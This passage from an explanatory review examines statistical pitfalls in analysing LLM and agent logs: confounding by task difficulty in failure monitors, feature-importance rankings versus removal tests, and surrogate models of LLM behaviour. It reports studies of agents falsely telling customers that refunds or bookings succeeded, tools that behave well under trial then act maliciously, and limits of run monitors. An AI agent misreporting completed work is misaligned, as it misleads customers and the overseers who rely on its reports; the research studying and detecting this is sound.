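Other results from the study make the LLM a likely confounder, because it seems to determine much of both the behaviour and the success rate. Changing the LLM within the SWE-agent framework moved the success rate by as much as 51.5 percentage points, while changing the framework around Claude 4 Sonnet moved it by only 3.8. Claude 4 Sonnet also performed nearly the same number of validation actions per run in SWE-agent and OpenHands (18.2 and 20.0), although the two frameworks gave it very different instructions.

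A regression with one intercept per agent would remove this confounding, but it would also remove most of the evidence. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined six agents in detail and found that each agent's average behaviour hardly changed with the size of the required fix. Claude 3 Opus, for example, began editing immediately on both small and large tasks. The intercepts would absorb such stable differences between agents, leaving only the variation between each agent's own runs to estimate the effect of early editing.

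The sample is also small, at 19 agents. A 95% confidence interval for the validation correlation runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.8, and even that assumes the agents are independent, when several share an LLM or a framework. One agent, combining the Trae framework with the LLM Doubao, solved 78.5% of tasks though only 0.1% of its steps were validation.

Agents can also behave very differently yet succeed about equally often. Badertdinov and Golubev examined 60 pairs of agents that shared a framework and had success rates within one percentage point. All 60 pairs differed on at least two of six measures of behaviour, such as the share of actions spent on exploration. When the researchers compared two halves of the same agent's runs, only 6.4% of comparisons differed on at least two measures, so random variation explains few of the differences between agents. Exploration may still be useful, since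 its benefit in one agent might offset some other weakness. But it is risky to infer from one successful agent's habits that other agents should copy them.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could use early edits to flag runs that are likely to fail. When used across many agents, such a monitor might mostly identify the weak ones, but an operator who has already chosen an agent and a task needs to know whether the current run is going badly.

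### Repeated runs by one agent on one task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses logs in which the same agent attempted the same task several times. With repeated runs, an analyst can hold both the agent and the task fixed by giving each combination of the two its own intercept in a regression. The intercept also accounts for some agents being unusually good at certain tasks.

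Their measure is AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk of failure than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5. They calculated AUROC both across all runs ("pooled") and only among runs by the same LLM on the same task ("within task").

An example from the paper shows how much pooled and within-task AUROC can differ. An agent solved one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor could score each run by its task's failure rate, without using anything else about the run. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it would rank 81 correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 would be ties, which count as half. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.90, but its within-task AUROC would be 0.50 because all runs of the same task get the same score.

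Pooled AUROC is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same LLM and task. In a log with thousands of tasks this share is minute, below 0.07% in all the main datasets. A predictor could therefore be perfect or useless within tasks without any visible effect on its pooled score.

The researchers fitted logistic regressions and tree ensembles to the first few turns of each run, using features such as message length, repetition and error words. They kept all runs on a task in the same fold. As a benchmark they used the failure rate for each LLM and task, calculated for the pooled score from the other runs:

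| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate only | SWE-agent, three Llama 3 models | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns | same | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns | same, if they lasted that long | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| First 2 to 20 turns | OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |

Most of the predictors' apparent skill early in a run came from differences in task difficulty. On the SWE-agent data, the score after five turns was 0.186 above chance when tasks were pooled, but only 0.043 above within tasks. For Qwen3-Coder, the predictors had no detectable skill within tasks.

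In a third dataset, with 17 LLMs and tasks from ten domains, the failure rate in the same LLM's other attempts at the same task predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. The features of the current run gave 0.726, and the two together gave 0.923, so recording the whole run added only 0.029. The failure rate alone was within the range of 0.85 to 0.94 reported for recent failure predictors.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested length, using ten attempts by Laguna-XS.2, an open LLM, at each of 500 tasks. They counted the tokens and turns a run had used at each of four points, the last after ten turns. In the pooled comparison, these counts predicted failure better than a classifier of the LLM's internal activity did, but their within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, which is about chance. They describe this as an extension of Mehtiyev and Assunção's result, though it doesn't test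 that result directly, because final length may still be related to success. It is the right test for early stopping, because a run's final length is unknown while the run is in progress.

They then simulated early stopping using recorded runs. For the same number of tokens, stopping the runs that a monitor flagged after five turns solved no more tasks than attempting the tasks one after another. Choosing tasks using another LLM's success rates solved 17 to 49 more tasks than early stopping. Knowing a task's difficulty is therefore useful for deciding where to use computation, even though it can't identify which attempt at the task will fail. To improve on this choice of tasks in the simulation, monitoring would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

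Runs still contain some information about their own outcome. For the same set of SWE-agent runs, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. It was also higher for weaker LLMs. The measure covers only combinations of LLM and task that have both successful and failed runs, which make up between 22% and 41% of the total in these datasets, but a monitor could distinguish good attempts from bad ones only in those cases.

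### Query wording and hallucinations

Studies of question wording face the same problem, because difficult questions may also be worded differently. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression to 369,837 queries to find which kinds of wording are associated with hallucinations (plausible but false answers). The queries, which they call "real-world", come from 13 public question-answering datasets rather than a log of ordinary use.

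GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each query. Watson and colleagues called a query safe if none of the answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were. Their scoring formula gives an LLM judge's yes/no verdict a weight of 0.6 and two measures of text similarity a combined weight of 0.4. The threshold is 0.5, so the verdict alone determines the result.

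The target has three ordered categories, so they used ordinal logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_i > k)}{P(Y_i \le k)} = x_i^{\top}\beta + \alpha_{d(i)} + \gamma_{s(i)} - \tau_k.$$

Here $k$ stands for either of the two boundaries between categories, and $\tau_k$ is its threshold. A single set of coefficients applies to both boundaries. The intercepts $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ allow for the dataset and the format of the question. The eight largest coefficients in their main table come from a version without these intercepts:

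| Feature | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | −1.106 | 0.33 |
| Lacks specificity | 0.868 | 2.38 |
| Complex clauses | 0.568 | 1.76 |
| Uses negation | 0.311 | 1.36 |
| Excessive details | 0.247 | 1.28 |
| Uses words that refer back, such as "it" | 0.214 | 1.24 |
| Number of clauses | −0.262 | 0.77 |
| Length in tokens | −0.212 | 0.81 |

The negative coefficient for length probably reflects the question format. Questions that come with a passage containing the answer have long prompts, and only 8.0% of them were risky. Among open-ended questions, 44.5% were risky, and the risk rose with length. Pooling the formats hides this positive relationship, much as in the invented table of runs.

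The two coefficients for clauses are also hard to interpret. Complex clauses seem to raise the risk and a higher total number of clauses seems to lower it, but it is hard to add complex clauses to a query without increasing the total.

To deal with confounding, Watson and colleagues estimated each query's propensity, the probability that it has a certain feature given its other features, dataset and format. They then compared queries of similar propensity with and without the feature. The share of risky queries was 20 to 21 percentage points higher among queries that lacked specificity, and 8 to 10 points higher among those with complex clauses. These estimates are more convincing than the coefficients because they come from comparing more similar queries.

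The method failed for answerability, the feature with the largest coefficient. About 93% of queries were labelled answerable, and only 34% had a propensity between 0.05 and 0.95, so there were too few comparable answerable and unanswerable queries. Watson and colleagues rightly report no adjusted effect for answerability. Its coefficient may also be partly circular, because GPT-4o both labelled the features and answered the questions. If it tended to label a question unanswerable when it didn't know the answer, the coefficient would partly measure GPT-4o's own knowledge.

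Dataset intercepts and propensities can't control for the difficulty of individual questions. Even within one dataset, a question that requires several facts may need more clauses and also be harder to answer. Watson and colleagues refitted the model leaving out one dataset at a time and got similar coefficients, but this wouldn't expose a confounder present in most of the datasets. A separate intercept for every question would control for difficulty if the data included versions of the same question with and without complex clauses. The six paraphrases can't be used for this because the researchers recorded only the original query's features.

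Watson and colleagues describe their evidence as "quasi-causal" at best and leave intervention studies to future work, but they still recommend rewriting queries. One of their rules is to add constraints such as a time or place. In their adjusted estimates, such constraints changed the share of risky queries by at most 0.3 points. Adding constraints may still help when a query is vague, but it also changes the question. "Tell me about Tesla" and a request to summarise one earnings call have different correct answers, and the second may be easier. Rewording a query while keeping its answer the same would be a fairer test of wording.

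## Agent failure detectors: importance rankings tested by removing features

Companies that run agents fit failure detectors to their logs to catch failed runs before customers do. Researchers often publish such a detector with a ranking of its features by importance. The ranking seems to show which features to keep logging and which of the agent's habits to correct. Two studies from 2026 also removed features and remeasured the detector's performance, so their results can be used to check whether the ranking is a good guide to what to log.

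### Agents that wrongly report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, where an agent tells a customer that a refund or booking has gone through but the database has no record of it. The data were 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Advani labelled 616 of the 1,730 failed runs as false successes because the closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no admission such as "I cannot".

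The detector is an XGBoost model that predicts whether a run is a false or a true success from the words and two-word phrases in the run's closing message. With runs split at random into training and test sets, its AUROC was 0.940, meaning that it correctly ranked 94% of pairs containing one false and one true success.

Advani ranked the features by gain, which measures how much the splits on a feature improve the fit. The top 30 features reportedly accounted for 22% of the total importance. When Advani removed all 30 and retrained the detector, the AUROC fell to 0.939, which means the detector misranked one more pair in every thousand. The 22% figure is doubtful because the 30 published importances add up to about 50%, but whichever figure is right, removing the features made practically no difference.

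Advani takes this as evidence that the detector does more than rediscover the phrases used for labelling. I find this argument weak because the detector can use similar phrases in place of the missing ones, such as "been updated" for "been processed". A better test used the whole run except the closing message, and the AUROC was still 0.924.

Random division also weakens both tests, because it puts runs of the same task in both parts. The name of a product or a flight can then reveal which task it is and how often agents fail at it. Thousands of words can do this, so a detector can easily do without 30 of them. Task difficulty alone can make a detector fairly accurate. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor for coding tasks that reached 0.841 from fixed properties of the task, before any run began. When Advani kept tasks apart, the AUROC with all features fell to 0.825, but Advani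 reports the removal of the 30 features only for the random division. General phrases such as "has been" might matter more when tasks are kept apart.

### Malicious tools that behave well at first

In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and do harm only when the agent's final call meets a hidden condition. They built 1,970 episodes, each with three trial calls and a proposed final call. Their classifiers predict whether the final call is malicious. This target is a property of the call, whereas Advani's combines what the agent claimed with what happened.

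One classifier was a random forest on simple numerical features. Yan and colleagues report each feature's Gini importance, a share of the forest's total improvement in sorting the training cases, and the change in score after removing that feature alone:

| Feature | Gini importance | Change in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the parameters | 69.2% | −0.8 |
| Number of parameters | 14.8% | −6.5 |
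| Safety keywords | 7.0% | −6.4 |
| High-impact keywords | 6.3% | −6.6 |
| Keywords that bypass checks | 2.7% | 0.0 |
| Each feature of the trial calls | under 0.1% | 0.0 |

Removing length, which had more than two thirds of the importance, barely reduced performance, while removing a feature with 7% reduced it eight times as much. This may be partly because length overlaps with the other features. In one published pair, the malicious call contains an extra parameter, "op=export", and sets two checks to "off" where the safe call has "on". Each difference makes the malicious call longer. A forest without the length column can still use counts of parameters and keywords, but a forest can't determine from length alone which keywords are present.

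The size of the losses is less certain. The score is

$$\max(0,\; 100 - 2a - 1.5r),$$

where $a$ is the percentage of malicious calls accepted and $r$ the percentage of normal calls rejected. Accepting 3.2% more of the malicious calls is enough to lose 6.4 points. Yan and colleagues don't give the score before removal, and in their main comparison the classifiers of this kind all score 0, from which no score can fall. The starting score here must have been at least 6.6. If it was about 6.6, removing any one of three features took the classifier to roughly zero, which would explain why the three losses are nearly identical. The table would then be unable to rank those three, and the true damage could be larger than it appears.

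Yan and colleagues also write that the two leading features explain 84% of the variance. Gini shares add up to 100% for any forest with at least one split, even one that predicts badly, so the 84% is a share of what the forest learned, not of the variance.

A different detector depended on the features of the trial calls, which look worthless in the table. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to classify the same episodes from a structured description. It scored 62.6 with the full description and 0 with only the final call's parameters. An operator who had stopped logging the trial calls because of the forest's results would have lost information that the better detector needed.

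### What gain and Gini importance count

Both measures come from the construction of the trees. For a yes/no target, the Gini impurity of a group of cases is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "yes" cases. It is 0 if all cases agree and 0.5 if they divide equally. A split's score is the fall in average impurity, weighted by the number of cases it affects. A feature's Gini importance is the summed score of the splits that use it, over all trees, as a share of the total for all features.

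The invented log of 400 requests from earlier is a good test because its LLM responds to drug names and ignores length. It refuses 40% of all requests, so the impurity is 0.48. Splitting by drug name gives groups with refusal rates of 10% and 70%, which lowers the average impurity to 0.30, for a credit of 0.18. Splitting by length gives refusal rates of 22% and 58%, for a credit of 0.065. Length gets this credit only because long requests tend to name drugs.

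A random forest considers a random selection of features at each split; suppose it considers one of the two here. Half of the trees then split on length first, which credits length with 0.065 and leaves 0.115 for the drug name. Over the whole forest, length receives 18% of the importance. But every tree also splits on the drug name, so each ends with the correct refusal rates (ignoring the random resampling of rows), and length makes no difference to any prediction.

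Gain measures the same kind of improvement for boosted trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In XGBoost, the gain of a split is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda}+\frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}-\frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}\right]-\gamma.$$

For a yes/no target, $G$ is the sum of the current errors (predicted probability minus outcome) on the left or right side of the split, and $H$ is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the same cases, where $p$ now means the predicted probability. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ penalize extreme predictions and unnecessary splits. The gain is large when the earlier trees predict too high on one side and too low on the other. XGBoost's default importance is the average gain per split, rescaled to add up to 1. A phrase used in one split with high gain can therefore rank above a phrase used in 50 splits with moderate gain.

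The next table shows four measures for the invented log. The gain column assumes boosted trees that consider both features at every split. The last two rows show losses in accuracy.

| Measure | Question it answers | Drug name | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | How much does an average split on this feature improve the fit to the training data? | 100% | 0% |
| Gini importance | What share of the forest's total fall in impurity comes from this feature? | 82% | 18% |
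| Permutation importance | How much worse does this fitted model predict when we shuffle the feature? | 0.30 | 0 |
| Removal with retraining | How much worse does a new model predict without the feature? | 0.12 | 0 |

### Why the four measures disagree

Importance rankings and removal tests disagree most when features can substitute for each other. If the log held two identical columns for drug names, the same kind of forest would give each 44% of the Gini importance, but removing either one and retraining would not make its predictions worse. Only retraining lets the model rely on the remaining features instead.

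Another cause is that analysts usually calculate gain and Gini importance on the training data, where a split that fits noise still adds to a feature's importance. A yes/no column can be split in only one place, while a length column with 200 different values can be split in 199, and the best of these will often look useful by chance. *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts* (2026) gives this bias as its reason for adding a permutation test on held-out data, and *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) makes the same criticism of split-based measures. The bias may also have inflated the 69% for parameter length, which takes far more values than a keyword count.

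Removing a low-ranked feature can also lower the score sharply. Impurity importance weights each split by the number of cases that reach it, so a feature that sorts out a small group of difficult cases gets a low value. If no other feature identifies that group, the detector will get those cases wrong without it, and a score that weights such errors heavily will fall a long way.

Researchers still use importance rankings to judge what would happen if features were removed. *BEACON* (2026) ranks the features of a hallucination detector by gain. The top 11 need only the text of the LLM's answers, and the twelfth needs the LLM's internal probabilities. *BEACON* concludes that working without access to the LLM's internals loses minimal information. That may be true, but the four internal features in the top 15 together account for 8.8% of the importance, and Yan and colleagues' table includes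 a feature with a smaller share whose removal lowered performance by 6.4 points. Testing the conclusion would require retraining the detector without the internal features.

Rankings can also understate the importance of similar features. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) ranks measures of a prompt's wording by how well they predict LLMs' performance on software requirements. Several variants of one measure, the ratio of different words to total words, have an average rank below 95th, and the paper calls vocabulary diversity irrelevant. But near-copies can each rank low because the importance is split among them. The rankings agree closely across five LLMs, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.95, but the same overlap among the prompts' features could affect every ranking. Removing all the variants together would be a fairer test of whether vocabulary diversity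 matters.

### Permutation importance in published studies of LLMs

A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports numerical permutation importances for the logged features of LLM runs. The closest is *CrossHallu* (2026), which studies hallucination detectors across languages and subjects. It shuffles whole groups of features in the test data, 20 times each, and measures the drop in AUROC. It also retrains the detector on subsets of the groups.

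The two methods broadly agree there. Within one language, the detector depends overwhelmingly, by both measures, on the LLM's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the LLM computes its next word. In a new language, every group of features has little importance. Shuffling by group probably helps the methods agree, because near-copies within a group can't replace one another. Hidden states are not part of logged behaviour, so an operator who rents an LLM over the internet usually can't use this detector.

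### Changing the prompt and asking the LLM itself

All the measures so far describe a detector or a surrogate. Two studies of credit risk instead changed the fields in a prompt and recorded how the LLM's own answer changed. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, October 2025), three small open LLMs used 21 fields, such as income and interest rate, to estimate the probability that a borrower would repay a loan.

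The researchers calculated SHAP values for the LLM itself. They started with a prompt containing the values of a typical loan, replaced them one at a time with the values of the loan under study, and asked the LLM for a new probability after each change. They repeated this with several random orders and several typical loans.

The cost is high. With four random orders, 22 prompts per order and five typical loans, one explanation takes

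$$4 \times 22 \times 5 = 440$$

calls to the LLM, so the 250 loans in the sample need about 110,000. Even this may be too low, because the paper elsewhere allows about 42 evaluations per order, which would give 840 calls per loan. An analyst who only wants a global ranking could apply permutation importance to the LLM directly, by swapping one field between loans and asking again. One round for 21 fields and 250 loans would take 5,500 calls, including the original prompts. A surrogate fitted to an existing log needs none.

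Querying the LLM directly removes the need to check how well a surrogate imitates it, but overlapping fields still make importance scores hard to interpret. A loan's sub-grade, such as B3, includes its grade, B. Google's Gemma-2-9B had a SHAP importance of 0.079 for grade and 0.046 for sub-grade, while LightGBM, a boosted-tree model trained on the loan data, had 0.013 and 0.062. The two models rank the fields in opposite order, but the fields give LightGBM much the same information. Changing one field at a time also produces contradictory prompts, such as one with grade A and sub-grade F2, and the LLM's answers to these prompts affect the scores.

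### The LLM's own account of its reasons

The December study, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared SHAP values with the LLMs' stated views on three tasks: company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of finance licences. In a separate prompt for each feature, the researchers asked whether it would have a positive, neutral or negative impact. They called the SHAP effect positive if its correlation with the feature's value was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. These are the average rates of agreement over the three tasks:

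| LLM | Asked for direction only | Also asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the LLMs can't identify how a feature affects their classifications. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the prompt asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task" and never mentioned the LLM's own estimates. An LLM could reasonably call profit a positive factor because it is useful for the task or good for the company, even though higher profits lower its estimate of bankruptcy. In both examples the paper plots, the LLM answered "positive" and the SHAP effect was strongly negative, which is as consistent with misunderstanding the question as with a lack of self-knowledge.

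The October study asked a clearer question, whether a feature would affect the loan application positively or negatively, and found less disagreement on the two features it examined closely. All three LLMs said that a high ratio of debt to income counts against repayment. The SHAP values matched this for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma high ratios raised the estimate. For sub-grade, the SHAP values matched the stated direction in all three. An auditor should believe the SHAP values over Gemma's statement about debt, because they measure how its estimates changed with the ratio.

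### What to stop logging and what to change

An operator who wants to save money by logging less should remove the candidate features one at a time, each time retraining the detector and testing it on tasks that were not in the training data. The test should use the threshold at which staff will review runs, because the AUROC can stay the same while the detector misses more of the worst cases. Retraining after each removal matters because, if two features are copies of each other, the detector needs the second once the first is removed.

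Neither a ranking nor retraining the detector can solve the separate problem of changing the agent's behaviour. "Has been" is the top feature in Advani's detector, but forbidding an agent to write it would not make the agent record a refund in the database. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success. The detector then classified ten of them as false successes, although the agents' actions had not changed. An instruction about wording could likewise change the detector's scores without helping customers. The operator also cannot vary such a feature in the prompt, as AlMarri and colleagues varied a borrower's income, because the agent produces it during the run.

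Adding an independent check that the task was done is a more promising change, though it doesn't appear in the ranking of phrases. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. Advani rightly treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis, because only one setting allowed it and that setting differed in other ways. An operator could test this by running the same airline tasks with and without an independent check of the database before the agent replies, and comparing how often the agent wrongly reports success.

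## When a surrogate predicts well and still misdescribes the model

Fidelity is not a safe guide to whether a surrogate's coefficients can be trusted, though readers tend to trust them when it is high and distrust them when it is low. Suppose an experimenter adds a phrase to a random half of the prompts, and the LLM refuses 20% of the prompts with the phrase and 10% of those without it. A surrogate with the phrase as its only feature explains 2% of the variance in refusals (0.0025 of 0.1275). Yet the phrase doubles the refusal rate, and confounding can't explain the difference because the experimenter assigned the phrase at random. The low fidelity means only that most of the variation has other causes. In a log of ordinary use, some of those causes could also be confounders.

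### A judge with no significant coefficients

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, asked whether an LLM in a long conversation needs to see its own earlier replies. For each turn, GPT-5 compared a reply written with the full conversation to one written without the LLM's earlier replies. The regression target was 1 if GPT-5 preferred the full-conversation reply on quality, and 0 if it preferred the other or declared a tie.

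The features included the turn number, the length of the earlier text and the type of request (a new question, or a follow-up with or without concrete feedback). Huang and colleagues also used embeddings, lists of 3,072 numbers that represent the content of a text. They made one for the request and one for the conversation so far, and compressed each to 20 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero.

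In cross-validation its F1 score was 0.61, and no coefficient was significant at the 5% level. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted wins that were real and the share of real wins that the model predicted.) Huang and colleagues conclude that the relationship between these features and the judge's preference is relatively weak.

That is a fair reading, but the F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the full conversation wins. A rule that uses no features and always predicts a win for the full conversation has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of turns on which the full conversation wins. If $p$ is 0.44, this rule also scores 0.61.

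A feature can matter even if its coefficient isn't significant. The coefficient for a new question was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.08. But when Huang and colleagues compared the types of request directly, the earlier replies helped most with follow-ups and made little difference to new questions. The embedding of a request probably contains much of the information about its type, so the surrogate may split the effect between the two features, as happened with the two copies of the drug column in the invented log. The penalty also pulls coefficients towards zero, and the usual confidence intervals don't account for this.

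A significant coefficient might not have explained much either. Nineteen of the 20 largest coefficients belong to embedding components, and nobody can say what the third component of a request's embedding, for example, measures. The published table also lists components numbered as high as 39, although the description gives only 20 per text, so the coefficients and the F1 score may come from different fits.

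Even so, Huang and colleagues used this kind of classifier to decide, turn by turn, whether to show an LLM its earlier replies. This kept over 99% of the performance of always showing them, while using 87% as many tokens. Their rule subtracts a penalty for long histories from the predicted probability, so it would save some tokens even with an uninformative classifier. A weak surrogate can help with a decision like this because the results can be measured directly, whether or not its coefficients are right.

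### Local fits that explain 17% to 42% of the variance

LAMP, the local surrogate that uses an LLM's own stated reasons as features, also has low fidelity. For GPT-4.1-mini, Chen and colleagues report an average $R^2$ of 0.42 on film reviews, 0.38 on harmless prompts that look harmful, and 0.17 on a dataset for detecting hate speech. For the three other LLMs they tested, the values were between 0.16 and 0.30.

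Noise alone produces some of the $R^2$ of 0.17. A linear model with five factors, fitted to 50 purely random answers, has an average $R^2$ of 5/49, or about 0.10, on those same answers. Chen and colleagues used five factors, and their introductory example has 50 answers. If their fits used about that many, 0.17 is not far above chance.

They attribute the low $R^2$ values mainly to how the LLM responds when it is almost certain of its answer. Changing the weight of a reason then hardly changes the reported probability, so there is little variance to explain. The surrogates did fit better where the LLM was unsure. A low $R^2$ near certainty could therefore mean that small changes to the stated reasons have little effect. Sending the same prompt several times would show how much of the remaining variation is random.

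Chen and colleagues also tested the surrogates on new text. An LLM rewrote each document to strengthen or weaken the stated factors, as when it changed "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging" in a film review. The underlying model then gave a probability and a new list of weights, and the surrogate predicted the probability from those weights. Its errors were mostly smaller than those of LIME, SHAP and a constant prediction, though SHAP did slightly better in two settings. This is evidence that an LLM's stated weights and stated probabilities change together on real text, but weaker evidence about the effect of the wording, because the surrogate used the LLM's own weights for the new text.

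LAMP's coefficients can therefore support a claim about the average direction in which GPT-4.1-mini's reported probability moves when a stated weight changes. They leave 58% to 83% of the variance unexplained, so they can't predict single answers well, and a coefficient near zero doesn't show that a factor has no effect. People found many of the directions sensible (84% for film reviews), but this adds little evidence that the coefficients describe the LLM correctly, because the LLM may behave in ways people wouldn't find sensible.

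### Planted flaws and an average R² of 0.976

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* tests the opposite case, in which fidelity is very high. The underlying models predicted death or disability after a stroke and weren't LLMs, but an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, analysed them. The researchers trained eight clean models and made 24 flawed copies. Each copy underestimated the risk of one group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an arbitrary jump in predicted risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

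Astra audited each model three times. It could only request predictions from the model, and it had to return a surrogate and a list of problems. The surrogates had an average $R^2$ of 0.976 on patients who joined the trial after those used for training. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 flaws detected (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%).

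| Type of model | Mean $R^2$ of Astra's surrogates | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine (an additive model with some pairwise interactions) | 0.990 | 6 of 6 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 6 of 6 |

The fidelity of the surrogates did not predict whether Astra found the flaws. Astra missed only one flaw, which was in the type of model with the most faithful surrogates, and found every flaw in the type with the least faithful ones. A single miss can't establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to treat a high $R^2$ as a sign that an audit has found the flaws.

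The missed flaw was the smallest reversal. In the clean logistic regression, visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are) raised the log-odds of death by 0.29, and in the flawed copy it lowered them by 0.29. An additive surrogate can represent this exactly, with a coefficient of −0.29, but a reader has to know that the sign should be positive to notice the error.

A surrogate could also get this sign wrong and keep a high $R^2$. Suppose it used +0.29 but otherwise matched the flawed model. Its predictions would differ from the model's by 0.58 for the 18% of patients with the disorder, which adds about 0.05 to the error variance. If the model's log-odds had a variance of 1.5, which is plausible for a model of this accuracy, $R^2$ would still be about 0.97.

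Astra's lists of problems are separate from its surrogates and also need checking. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits, but 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also listed at least one problem. Of the checkable reports, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of these failures described steps that were real but small, while 15% of all checkable reports had no counterpart in the model. A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws, though its programmers knew what kinds to look for. Astra's prompt named the same three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well Astra would find a kind it wasn't told about.

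The high fidelity also made Astra's surrogates harder to read. They had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for a human analyst's surrogates, whose average $R^2$ was 0.959. A faithful surrogate also reproduces the noise a model has learned, and the clean models had learned a good deal of it. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in them, but only 11% held in the later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables.

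### A rule that affects one request in a hundred

A surrogate can agree with an LLM 99% of the time and miss one of its rules completely. Suppose an LLM receives 10,000 requests and refuses the 2,000 that name a drug. It also refuses 100 others because they are in Welsh. A surrogate with the single rule "refuse if the request names a drug" gives these results:

| Requests | Number | LLM | Surrogate | Agreement |
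|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a drug | 2,000 | refuses | refuses | 100% |
| No drug, in Welsh | 100 | refuses | answers | 0% |
| No drug, in another language | 7,900 | answers | answers | 100% |
| All | 10,000 | | | 99% |

The surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.94, which also looks excellent. Recording the language wouldn't necessarily help, because a decision tree that must keep at least 2% of the cases in each branch can't put the 100 Welsh requests in a branch of their own. A bigger random test set would only measure the 99% agreement more precisely. With a small one, the analyst might see no disagreement. The chance that 300 randomly chosen requests include none of these 100 is about $0.99^{300}$, or 5%.

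The remedy is to choose test cases on purpose. One flaw in the stroke models changed predictions only for unconscious patients, who made up 1% of the total, and Astra found it in all three audits. The change was large, and Astra could construct unconscious patients instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. An operator can likewise write 50 requests in each language the service supports and report agreement separately for each language.

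### Equally good surrogates with different reasons

Two surrogates can have almost the same fidelity and attribute the LLM's decisions to different features. Suppose one column of a log records whether a request names a drug, and another records whether it asks about a dose. The columns match in 98% of requests. One surrogate uses only the first column and the other uses only the second. In a test set of 500 requests, they make different predictions for ten, so their agreement with the LLM can differ by at most two percentage points. Most of the evidence about which surrogate is right comes from those ten requests. The analyst can get more evidence by writing prompts that name a drug without asking about a dose, and prompts that ask about a dose without naming a drug.

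In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the more flexible surrogates predicted choices about as well as the original but occasionally misdescribed the model by indicating a different driver. The disagreement is likely to be larger in ordinary logs, where features overlap more.

*Surrogate Fidelity* reports much more disagreement, although its surrogates are other LLMs rather than simple models. The researchers gave 11 LLMs 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds of the two answers. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. The median squared correlation between pairs of LLMs was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of deletion. When an open LLM was the surrogate for a closed one, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. The paper concludes that models often give the same answer for different reasons.

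The gap probably overstates the disagreement. The effect of a deletion is the difference between two measurements and contains noise from both, so the effects can correlate only modestly even when two LLMs rely on the same sentences. The gap also narrows when the comparison covers only questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses when both LLMs answer correctly. Even so, a squared correlation of about 0.4 is too low for an auditor to assume that a sentence matters as much to a closed LLM as it does to an open one.

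When several surrogates predict well, a company can also publish the most flattering one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a simple surrogate can agree closely with an unfair model while appearing much fairer. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found in *How Do I Fool You?* that misleading explanations could raise people's trust in a model they had reason to reject. In *Characterizing the Risk of Fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues found that such surrogates can keep their fidelity on people who weren't in the data used to build them, so testing on new cases doesn't reliably expose them. These studies used models of tabular data rather than LLMs, but the problem doesn't depend on the type of model. An auditor is safer fitting a separate surrogate and testing the LLM on edited prompts than relying on the company's surrogate.

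### Good on average, poor within groups

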